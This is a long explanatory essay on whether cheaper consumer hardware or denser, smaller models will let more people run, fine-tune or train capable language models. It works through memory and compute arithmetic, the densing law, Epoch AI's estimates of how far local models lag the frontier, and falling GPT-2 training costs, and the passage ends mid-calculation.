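# Cheaper consumer hardware or smaller models: which would change who can train capable AI

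## What it takes to run a model and what it takes to train one

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Only a few companies can pay for the computing needed to build the most capable ones. Anthropic, which develops Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. According to a report on AI trends by the Center for a New American Security, rising costs may leave an oligopoly at the frontier of research. The report also predicts that capabilities will spread quickly once somebody has reached them, because they become cheaper to reproduce.

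Two developments could loosen the hold of those few companies. Consumer machines such as gaming PCs and laptops could become powerful enough for the work, or capable models could shrink until they fit the machines people already own. Either would let people run a capable model on their own machines, but someone who can run a model may still have no prospect of training one like it. The gap between running and training can mostly be worked out with a short calculation.

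### What a model consists of

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and predicts which token comes next. It computes the prediction by multiplying and adding with a very large set of stored numbers, called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a "27B" model has 27 billion. To write a paragraph, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and goes through its parameters again to produce the next.

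Training sets the values of the parameters, usually in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Developers track this stage by the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, some procedure scores the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the parameters towards those that scored well. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this is the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. The pretraining loss does not measure these gains.

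OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters, or weights, of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Other developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The example from here on is Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that the licence lets developers use, change and redistribute the model commercially.

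### Running a model

A machine that runs a model has to hold the parameters in memory. The space they need is

$$\text{memory in bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

with the 8 there because a byte is 8 bits. Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits per parameter. At that precision 27 billion parameters take 54 GB, and the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 32 GB.

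Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by rounding each parameter so that it takes fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the same model needs 13.5 GB and fits on the card with room to spare. NVIDIA's *How to Accelerate Larger LLMs Locally on RTX With LM Studio* makes the same calculation for an older 27B model and adds 1 to 5 GB for overhead.

Actual files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. The 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B is around 17 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. Practical formats keep some parts of the model at higher precision and store extra numbers that describe the rounding, so *How much VRAM do you need for a local LLM?* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests planning for 0.55 to 0.65 GB per billion parameters. The conversation also takes up memory, because the model keeps intermediate results for every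 token it has processed. In measurements Popular AI cites, a 4-bit 32B model used 19.9 GiB with room for about 4,000 tokens of text and 27.2 GiB with room for 32,000 (a GiB is 7% more than a GB). A 24 GB card could therefore hold that model for a short chat but run out of memory on a long document.

Rounding reduces quality somewhat. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives a plausible rule of thumb that rounding to 4 bits usually lowers a model's score by 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks on which an earlier Qwen 27B model scores 46. Below 4 bits, the loss can be much easier to see. In *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, Bartlett (2026) tried a version of Qwen3.8-27B in which each parameter can take only three values. The file shrank to 7.2 GB and the model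 produced text 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version, but it got 12 of 47 items right on Bartlett's own routing test, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version. The test was small and the whole drop came from a single field of the answers, so the result is better evidence that such losses can be concentrated than of their average size.

The arithmetic needed to run a model follows from its size as well:

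$$\text{operations per token} \approx 2 \times \text{active parameters}$$

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains that the 2 in the formula stands for the one multiplication and one addition each token requires for each parameter in use. The formula leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, which took under 10% of the total computation in the models of that time. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), attention can safely be left out when the number of tokens in view is well below twelve times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. For a width of 5,000, that means well under 60,000 tokens. For a very long document, the formula underestimates the computation.

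For the 27B model the formula gives 54 billion operations per token. A gaming card that sustained $10^{14}$ operations a second could therefore process about 1,850 tokens a second, but in a chat with one person it is far slower because it has to read all the parameters from memory for every token. The RTX 5090 reads 1.8 TB a second, which allows at most about 105 tokens a second for a 17 GB file. Memory speed limits laptops even more. A 70B model at 4 bits reads about 40 GB per token, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives 8 to 12 tokens a second for it on a MacBook Pro that reads 546 GB a second. To run a model, a home machine therefore needs enough memory first, then fast memory, and only after that fast arithmetic.

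The formula counts only active parameters because some models use a design called mixture of experts. In a "dense" model such as Qwen3.8-27B, every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The amount of arithmetic and of data read from memory then depends on the active parameters, but the memory still has to hold all the parameters. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 142 GB of memory, more than ten times as much as the 27B model, but about half as many operations per token. One developer reduced it to 80.8 GB, small enough for a 128 GB laptop, by storing most of the experts at around 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8.

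Alibaba's larger Qwen3.8 model is too big for a household to run. It has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion of them per token, so it needs only three and a half times as much arithmetic per token as the 27B model. At 4 bits per parameter, however, it fills 1.2 TB, and storing the parameters alone would take 38 RTX 5090s.

### Training a model from the start

Training requires the same pass through the parameters and then a second, more expensive one:

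$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Two of the six operations are the forward pass, which makes the prediction, as in running the model. The other four are the backward pass, in which the algorithm works out how to change the model. It computes how the error depends on each parameter and on the intermediate results, and each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate in 2020, and researchers still use it. For a mixture of experts, the estimate counts only the active parameters. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) applies the same counting to "looped" models, which send each token through one block of parameters several times and repeat the arithmetic on every loop. Such a model does a lot of arithmetic for the memory it occupies, the reverse of a mixture of experts.

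Now take the 27B model and a training set of 20 trillion tokens, a round figure chosen for illustration. The bill is

$$6 \times (2.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations.}$$

A card that sustains $10^{14}$ operations a second needs $3.2 \times 10^{10}$ seconds for that, or a little over a thousand years. The speed is an assumption, since the real figure depends on the number format and on how well the software keeps the card busy, but even a card twice as fast would need five centuries. At the assumed speed, finishing in three months would take about 4,100 cards, even if exchanging results between them added no time.

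The 27B model's training compute is also modest by frontier standards. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion of the article by Anthropic's Kaplan. That upper limit is about thirty times what the 27B model needed, and would take the same card about 32,000 years.

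The figure of 3.2 × 10^24 operations covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning adds to it and takes more computation per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the count for GRPO, a widely used method in which the model writes a group of answers to every prompt. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or two operations per parameter. Evaluating the token with a reference copy of the model takes another two, and learning from it takes the usual six, for a total of ten. How much this adds to the training total depends on how many answers the developer has the model write.

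Memory is the other obstacle. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on memory-saving methods for very large models, breaks down what the standard training procedure stores for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, at 16 bits
- 2 bytes for the gradient, the direction in which to change it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages, of recent gradients and of their squares, which set the size of each step

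That makes 16 bytes per parameter, a figure *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. For 27 billion parameters, this comes to 432 GB, not counting intermediate results, while running the model at 4 bits takes 13.5 GB. Simply quantizing everything would not help much, because each training step changes a parameter by a tiny amount, and at low precision most of those changes would round to zero. The procedure keeps a precise copy of the parameters for this reason.

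Time is a much bigger obstacle than memory. A determined hobbyist could in principle assemble fourteen RTX 5090s, which together have 448 GB, just over the 432 GB needed, but training on them would take more than seventy years.

A person can still train a small model at home, but not one like the models they can download for the same card. In a year, that card can perform $3.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on roughly 500 billion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, such a model needs 16 GB, so it fits in the card's memory.

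### Adapting a model that already exists

Adaptation, or fine-tuning, falls between running a model and training one from scratch. It means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write notes in its house format, or a programmer might fine-tune one to handle an obscure language better. The formula for the number of operations is the same as for training, but with far fewer tokens. Ten million tokens, a fair-sized collection of examples, require $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations for the 27B model, which the gaming card can do in four and a half hours.

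So time is no longer a problem, but memory still is. Fine-tuning every parameter in the standard way still takes about 16 bytes per parameter. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports 239 GB for a 13B model, or 18 bytes per parameter. The paper also tests methods that skip the backward pass. They shift the parameters slightly, check whether the error rises or falls, and use the result to decide which way to adjust them. One such method, at 16-bit precision, reduced the requirement to 74 GB, which is still more than two RTX 5090s hold.

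Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, goes further by leaving the original parameters alone. A model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Where full fine-tuning would change a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA freezes $W$ and trains a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, where $r$ is small. The correction has $2dr$ adjustable numbers in place of $d^2$. With $d = 5{,}000$ and $r = 16$, that is 160,000 instead of 25 million, or 0.64%. Only those numbers need gradients and running averages. If the same share held across the whole 27B model, the adjustable numbers, with their gradients and running averages, would take about 3 GB. The frozen parameters never change, so they can stay at 4 bits in their 17 GB. The total is about 20 GB, which leaves about 12 GB of a 32 GB card for intermediate results.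 The software no longer requires a specialist. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 27B* advertises a desktop program that both runs and fine-tunes the model.

LoRA can make only a restricted kind of change to a model. It works well for teaching a format, a style or a narrow task, but nearly everything the adapted model can do still comes from the pretraining that somebody else paid for.

### Who can do each today

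Anyone who can afford a good gaming PC can run a fairly capable model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming card, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers more often tune small open models to particular benchmarks. Adapting a model with LoRA requires the same machine, some time and a good set of examples. Full fine-tuning of a 27B model requires a server with several data-centre processors, which a university group or a small company can rent for a few days.

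Training such a model from scratch takes thousands of processors running for months and staff who can keep them working together. Only well-funded companies and state-backed laboratories can do this, and among them only large developers train frontier models.

Everyone outside that last group depends on what developers in it, or just behind it, decide to release. Alibaba released its 27B model under a permissive licence but added restrictions to the larger one. People who have downloaded a model can keep their copies, but they could not produce the next model with LoRA, however skilled they were.

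### The two trends in these terms

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a compact way to write down what has to change. An investment of $i$ dollars buys a number of operations $b$, and those operations yield a model with performance $p$:

$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b)$$

The function $f_h$ is hardware price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys. The function $f_a$ is algorithmic efficiency, the ability a model gains from a given amount of training compute. Both improve over time, and together they can greatly lower the cost of training a model to a given level of ability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

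Better consumer hardware changes $f_h$. It raises what a household can supply without changing what the 27B model requires. Consumer hardware can already run the model. Training it on one machine within a year would require a machine that sustains about $10^{17}$ operations a second, a thousand times the rate assumed above, and has over 400 GB of memory fast enough to keep up.

If a 13.5B-parameter model could match today's 27B one, it would need half the memory and arithmetic to run, and half the memory to train. Training compute might not halve, because it also depends on the number of tokens. A developer may get the smaller model to match by overtraining, which means using far more text than would minimise training compute, or by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger model that someone must build first. With half the parameters and twice the text, or 40 trillion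 tokens, the model would run in under 7 GB but still take 3.2 × 10^24 operations to train.

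## The case that smaller models will spread frontier capability

The hopeful view of small models is that they could make the machines people already own more capable. A 32 GB gaming card bought today will have the same memory in two years, but if developers learn to get more ability out of each billion parameters, it will run a much better model by then at no extra cost to its owner. In the slides for *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Neil Thompson, who directs the research group MIT FutureTech, says that if only big models have advanced capabilities, AI becomes a natural monopoly dominated by a few companies or countries. If small models have them too, the technology spreads widely, which gives everyone better tools, including cybercriminals.

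### The densing law

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, wanted one number for how much ability a model packs into its parameters. They called it capability density:

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}(S)}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the model's actual number of parameters and $S$ is its benchmark score. $\hat{N}(S)$ is its effective size, the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to reach the same score. A 4B model that does as well as a 12B reference model has a density of 3.

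The reference family exists only at tiny sizes, so most effective sizes are extrapolations. The researchers trained six models, with between 5 million and 800 million parameters, on the data behind an existing small model. For each one they measured the loss $L$ on the correct answers to benchmark questions, meaning how badly the model predicted them. Then they fitted a curve:

$$L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

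$D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The curve estimates the loss of larger reference models that nobody trained. A second curve converts loss into a score. Xiao and colleagues fitted it to well-trained open models because most of the tiny models scored no better than random guessing. They chose an S-shaped curve that flattens out at chance on one end and at the best achievable score on the other. To find a model's density, they used both curves in reverse, converting its score to a loss and that loss to the size of a reference model trained on a trillion tokens.

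They did this for 29 open models, starting with Llama 1, which Meta released in February 2023. The scores came from five benchmarks that cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1. By 2024 the densest models, such as Google's Gemma-2-9B, had reached about 3. A straight line fits the record-holders well when density is on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln(\rho_{\max}) = At + B$$

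With $t$ in days since Llama 1, $A$ was about 0.0073, so density doubles every $\ln 2 / A \approx 95$ days. (The paper's headline figure of 3.3 months comes from rounding $A$ to 0.007.) *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, this version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and estimates a doubling time of 3.5 months.

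To see how fast that is, take a 70B model that is as dense as any model of its day. A year later the record density is $2^{12/3.5} \approx 10.8$ times higher, so a new model could match the old one with

$$\frac{70}{10.8} \approx 6.5 \text{ billion parameters.}$$

At 4 bits per parameter, that shrinks the model from 35 GB, slightly too much for the best gaming card, to a little over 3 GB, which fits on a phone. Using the 3.3-month figure instead gives 5.6 billion parameters, or 2.8 GB.

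Xiao and colleagues also combined their trend with an estimate that the computing power of chips at a given price doubles every 2.1 years. On the combined trend, the effective size of the largest model that a chip of fixed price can run doubles every 88 days. Without any progress in chips, the doubling would take about 99 days. If these rates are right, nearly nine tenths of the growth in what a home machine can run comes from better models, and someone who never upgrades their hardware misses relatively little.

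A rough check using data from outside the paper supports the same conclusion. jhammant's *The LLM Time Machine* lists Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, from September 2024, at 71 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 49 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI's data includes an 8B DeepSeek model from May 2025 that scores 74 and 61 on the same tests. The densing law predicts that a model would have needed about 14 billion parameters to match Qwen by then. The comparison somewhat favors the smaller model, because it writes out long reasoning before it answers, while the law covers only "base" models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

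The law describes a trend in benchmark scores, and its discoverers acknowledge problems with those scores. Some developers tune their models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. The trend also fails for at least one kind of ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no such improvement in how many obscure facts a model of a given size stores. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density mainly to more and better training data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and processing more tokens costs more money. Better compression of finished models does not explain the rise. Xiao and colleagues examined several small models made by pruning or distilling a larger one, and all but one were less dense than the original.

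### How far one gaming card is behind the frontier

Density compares open models with one another. Epoch AI asked how far the best model on a home machine trails the best model anywhere, and its answer from August 2025 was 6 to 12 months. To get there, it first estimated the largest model that fits entirely in the memory of Nvidia's top gaming card at 4 bits per parameter, with room for about 8,000 tokens of text. The limit was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090. It then drew one trend line through the scores of the best open models under the limit and another through the scores of the best models of any size, and measured the average distance between the lines in months. The four measures gave:

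- 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index
- 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro
- 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond
- 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers

The longest lag is on LM Arena, the only measure that reflects what users prefer, which fits Epoch's warning that developers tune small models to particular benchmarks. But small models were also gaining faster on LM Arena, at 125 rating points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

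The 8,000-token allowance favors the small models. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the memory for intermediate results from 6.6 to about 15 GiB. By the same formula, this would reduce the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 from 40 billion to about 25 billion parameters.

In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch concluded from this work that whatever appears at the frontier will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, and that this leaves regulators with fewer options. The data support that timing on three of the four measures, but on LM Arena the lag is slightly over a year.

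Epoch has published no new edition of the comparison, going by the list in *Open-weight models*, which runs to October 2026. Its newer figures cover open models of any size, most of which no household could run. In May 2026 Epoch put their lag at four months on its own composite index. The lag is probably at least that long for models that fit on one card. The four-month estimate may also be too low, since *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, which developers cannot train for.

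Separate scores allow a rough update of the one-card figure. Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba released in April 2026, scores 88 on GPQA Diamond, according to jhammant. The highest score in Epoch's 2025 data was 87, for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, so the small model reached that level about nine months later. On MMLU-Pro it scores 86, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 13 months earlier, although frontier scores on that test had almost stopped rising. These scores come from different testers and could easily be off by a point or two, but they give no sign that the 2025 lag has grown much or closed.

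The strongest single result came in August 2026, when Qwen3.8-27B, the example in the previous section, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. The programmer Simon Willison, who tests local models on his laptop, pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It was one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.7 trillion parameters.

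### Two years on the same laptop

Epoch's comparison mixes improvements in hardware and models, because the limit on model size rose from 28 to 40 billion parameters when Nvidia released a card with more memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* comes closer to isolating the effect of better models. From May 2024 to May 2026, the most expensive MacBook Pro had at most 128 GB of memory. That memory became about 50% faster, which makes models answer faster but does not let larger ones fit. For five dates in that period, the article identifies the best open model that fits in 128 GB and writes at least five tokens a second.

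| Date | Model | Parameters | Used per token | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70B | 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72B | 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 117B | 5.1B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284B | 13B | 47 |

The March 2025 row looks wrong, because Qwen 2.5 72B was still available and scored higher. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model Alibaba released that month, would have been a better choice, and it fits easily on the laptop. It scored 48 on the older version of the index in Epoch's data, while Alibaba's ordinary 32B model scored 26. So part of the jump that the article dates to the second half of 2025 had already happened by March. The start and end of the series are unaffected.

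The article credits three changes, one of which is the mixture-of-experts design. A 70B dense model had been about the practical limit, at 8 to 12 tokens a second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has more parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them per token, and runs at 40 to 60 tokens a second.

Quantization then allowed much larger models of this kind to fit in memory. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120B at about 4 bits per parameter, so the model that runs on a laptop is the same one that testers score. DeepSeek V4 Flash fits only because a developer stored most of its experts at around 2 bits per parameter.

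The third change, reasoning training, may matter most for ordinary machines. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Qwen3.6-27B was trained this way and scores 46, one point below DeepSeek V4 Flash. It takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, so it does not need a 128 GB laptop.

Smaller models still reason at length, however, so the computation per answer has not fallen nearly as fast as the number of parameters. Qubrid, a company that sells access to models, lists three scores for Qwen3.8-27B: 35 with reasoning switched off, 44 at the medium setting and 52 at the highest. About a third of the top score depends on long reasoning. At the highest setting, the model takes 28.8 minutes per index task on a server that generates 64 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis. Willison got about 25 tokens a second from the previous 27B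 model on his laptop. At that speed, a task would take over an hour if generating tokens takes up most of the time.

Advocates of small models often cite Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.6-27B beats the company's earlier flagship, a mixture of experts with 397 billion parameters, on all major coding benchmarks. The download also shrank from 807 GB to 55.6 GB. But the new model does more arithmetic per token, because it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each one while the old model uses 17 billion. The older model still does better in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

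*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* sums up its series as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law. That figure means little, because a model with 40 points on the Artificial Analysis index is not twice as intelligent as one with 20. The scores also change when Artificial Analysis changes the tests. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 in August and now scores 20, on a version where the median for open models between 4B and 40B is 11. The article extrapolates to a score of 75 in May 2027, but its own doubling time would give 102, on an index built from tests that top out at 100.

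The scores also come from full-precision models on servers, while the laptop runs copies with rounded weights. The loss from rounding is slightly larger for the 2-bit DeepSeek and could reverse the order of the top two models, but it is far too small to explain a rise from 10 to 47. Whatever the right unit of measurement is, the best model for this laptop improved enormously while the laptop's memory stayed the same.

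### When today's frontier will fit a home machine

Several people have predicted when the next step will happen. In *The Desktop Frontier*, presented at a conference in mid-2026, Ahmad Osman predicts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and he calls that date conservative. His company, Osmantic, helps people run models on their own hardware. GLM-5.2, one of the best open models at the time, has 744 billion parameters and needs a server with eight professional cards or a very expensive workstation.

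The densing law gives a similar date. If the gaming card holds 40 billion parameters, the model has to shrink by a factor of 18.6. That takes 4.2 halvings, or about 15 months.

By one measure, it took far less time. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 points in August 2026, one point behind GLM-5.2 and more than a year ahead of Osman's date. Whether this counts as the same class of capability depends on how much one trusts the index. Osman also considers other things, such as whether a local model can work inside a coding tool like Claude Code. He says none could until the middle of 2025, and the first that could needed at least four gaming cards or one professional card.

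Others predict that consumer hardware will run models as capable as the closed frontier ones. In August 2026 Yuchen Jin, in a post that ℏεsam (2026) quoted, predicted that a gaming PC would run "Fable 5-class intelligence" at decent speed by the end of 2027. Claude Fable 5 is a model that Anthropic released in 2026. Jin's evidence is that a gaming PC ran a 70B model at about 2 tokens a second in 2024 and the 284B DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 24 in 2026. This shows that bigger models are running faster, but not that small models are catching up with Fable 5. The date is still reasonable, because if Epoch's lag of 6 to 12 months still holds, a model that existed in August 2026 should have a match on a gaming card by August 2027. No measured trend supports ℏεsam's much stronger prediction that open models at the level of Mythos, another Anthropic model, will run by 2027 on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's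 computer the size of a bank card.

Saagar Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, is more careful. He asks when such models will run on an ordinary laptop that costs $1,000 today, assuming laptops don't improve. He starts from a four-month lag between closed models and large open ones, then estimates how long it will take for models small enough to run on a laptop to match the large open ones. His dates are for equal benchmark scores, and he expects equal performance in real work to take another 6 to 12 months. Only Pateder's forecast makes that distinction explicit, and the difference between Epoch's LM Arena figure and its other three suggests he is right to make it.

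### How small a useful model could be

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks most people do not need a model that matches a frontier model on everything the benchmarks measure. In June 2025 he described a race to build a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopaedic knowledge in return for ability. According to Blockchain.News, in *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*, the model would be always on by default on every personal computer and work with the applications there.

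Karpathy argues that knowledge and reasoning are separate, and that today's models rely too much on what they have memorised. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Karpathy's view that this is part of why AI agents do badly when a task differs from anything on the internet. People have to look for general patterns because they remember poorly. A model with little stored knowledge would have to do the same, and could look up facts when it needed them. According to Global Advisors, by October 2025 Karpathy thought a billion parameters might be enough for this cognitive core, which would take up half a gigabyte at 4 bits per parameter. It remains a research goal, since nobody has yet built a model of that size that reasons like a frontier model. One advantage of the idea over the densing law is that it allows from the start for small models knowing less.

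Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia make a more practical argument in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in steps, and it may call the model thousands of times for one job. Most of those calls are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in a form or choosing which tool to use next. A small model tuned for such a step can do it as well as a large one. *Agentic AutoSurvey* (2025) reports their estimate that moving even some of the calls to small models could cut costs by orders of magnitude. If they are right, small models can take over much of the work without matching the frontier, and large ones are needed only for the hard steps.

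User reports fit this modest version of the case. Georgi Gerganov, who wrote llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models at home, said in June 2026 that he had used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for a month and a half. He gives it small, mundane coding tasks, "nothing really impressive, but definitely a helpful tool for a maintainer."

### Why it would matter who runs the model

The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel makes the fullest social argument in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step towards a less dystopian future* (2026). Raffel suspects that the big AI companies plan to earn back their investment by automating labour. An AI worker that is quicker and cheaper than a person could replace them even if its work were worse, and the wages would then go to the company that supplies it. Customers also give up control, because providers withdraw model versions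 that people rely on and hide how a model reached its answer. Running a model on the user's own machine avoids both problems and spreads out the electricity demand that data centres concentrate in a few places.

Raffel admits that this alone would not protect anyone's job, since an employer can run a local model as easily as an employee can. The essay therefore proposes that each person have a model fine-tuned to their own voice, tastes and habits. If working with someone were the only way to get access to their model, each person's labour would become more valuable. This is the weakest step in the argument, because it requires some way to stop others from stealing or copying the model, as Raffel acknowledges, and because an employer who pays for the machine may well claim the model too.

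A personal model of this kind needs only fine-tuning, which a gaming card can handle, rather than training from scratch. It also does not need to be at the frontier. Raffel expects local models to become "good enough" for most work soon, whether or not their lag behind the frontier shrinks. Raffel notes that an Alibaba model from April 2026, small enough to run on a laptop, already scores about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Pateder similarly argues that Fable 5 is a great advance for difficult software engineering but no better at planning dinner.

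Raffel acknowledges that open models are still awkward to set up and that their safety training is easier to remove than that of closed models. He would rather make removing it so expensive that misuse isn't worthwhile than keep models closed. He also worries that the best open models come from rich companies, many of them Chinese, which may stop giving them away as they become more expensive to make. He proposes using public money to train open models.

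## The case that consumer machines will be able to train capable models

Some engineers want to make training cheap, so that people at home no longer depend on the models that companies choose to give away. They can point out that training a model as good as one that cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019 now costs about $40 on one rented server. Groups of strangers have also trained a model with 72 billion parameters by linking their machines over the internet.

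### GPT-2 for forty dollars

GPT-2 was OpenAI's best language model in 2019, and its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. Andrej Karpathy, who proposed the "cognitive core", maintains nanochat, free code for training a small chatbot from start to finish. Contributors compete to train a model that beats GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, in the shortest time on one server with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre cards.

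In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in January, Karpathy says OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, while nanochat beat GPT-2's score in 3.04 hours for about $73. That is a 600-fold reduction in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy calls that rate an underestimate and expects further gains. In March, a switch to a better training set cut nanochat's training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, and Apidog, a software company, has since listed a record of 1.65 hours. Apidog prices that run at $48, but at Karpathy's rate of $24 an hour for the server it comes to about $40.

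Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of GPT-2 helps separate the contribution of hardware from that of methods and data. It took 24 hours and cost $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. He used the same kind of server as in 2026, so almost all the gains since then come from methods, software and data. For the years before 2024, Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that hardware became about 10 times cheaper per operation. Better data and less repetition of the same text reduced the number of operations about threefold. Fuller use of the hardware probably accounts for the remaining factor of about two.

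| | 2019 to 2024 | 2024 to 2026 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a GPT-2-class model | $43,000 to $672 | $672 to $40 | $43,000 to $40 |
| Total reduction | 64× | 17× | about 1,100× |
| From cheaper hardware | 10× | 1.2× | 12× |
| From methods, software and data | 6× | 15× | about 90× |

The first column is rough because OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, and Gundlach thinks the inputs could easily be off by a factor of four. The second column is more reliable because the hardware stayed the same, though the 2024 run and nanochat had different target tests.

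The NanoGPT speedrun, a related contest, holds the hardware fixed. Entrants use eight H100 GPUs to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a set loss. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Most of the speedup came from techniques that entrants took from published papers and software libraries. Their own inventions contributed a factor of 1.6, but one of them, a training algorithm called Muon, has since been used to train large Chinese models such as Kimi K2.

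On October 28, 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record training time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, about 400 times faster than the first entry. The method gives the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. The hints probably help a tiny model far more than a large one, which has already learned the common phrases. METR also warns that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with 100 billion.

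All these records come from data-centre cards, but a gaming card could do the same work more slowly. Karpathy's 2024 run processed about 30 billion tokens, so it took

$$6 \times (1.5 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \approx 2.7 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations.}$$

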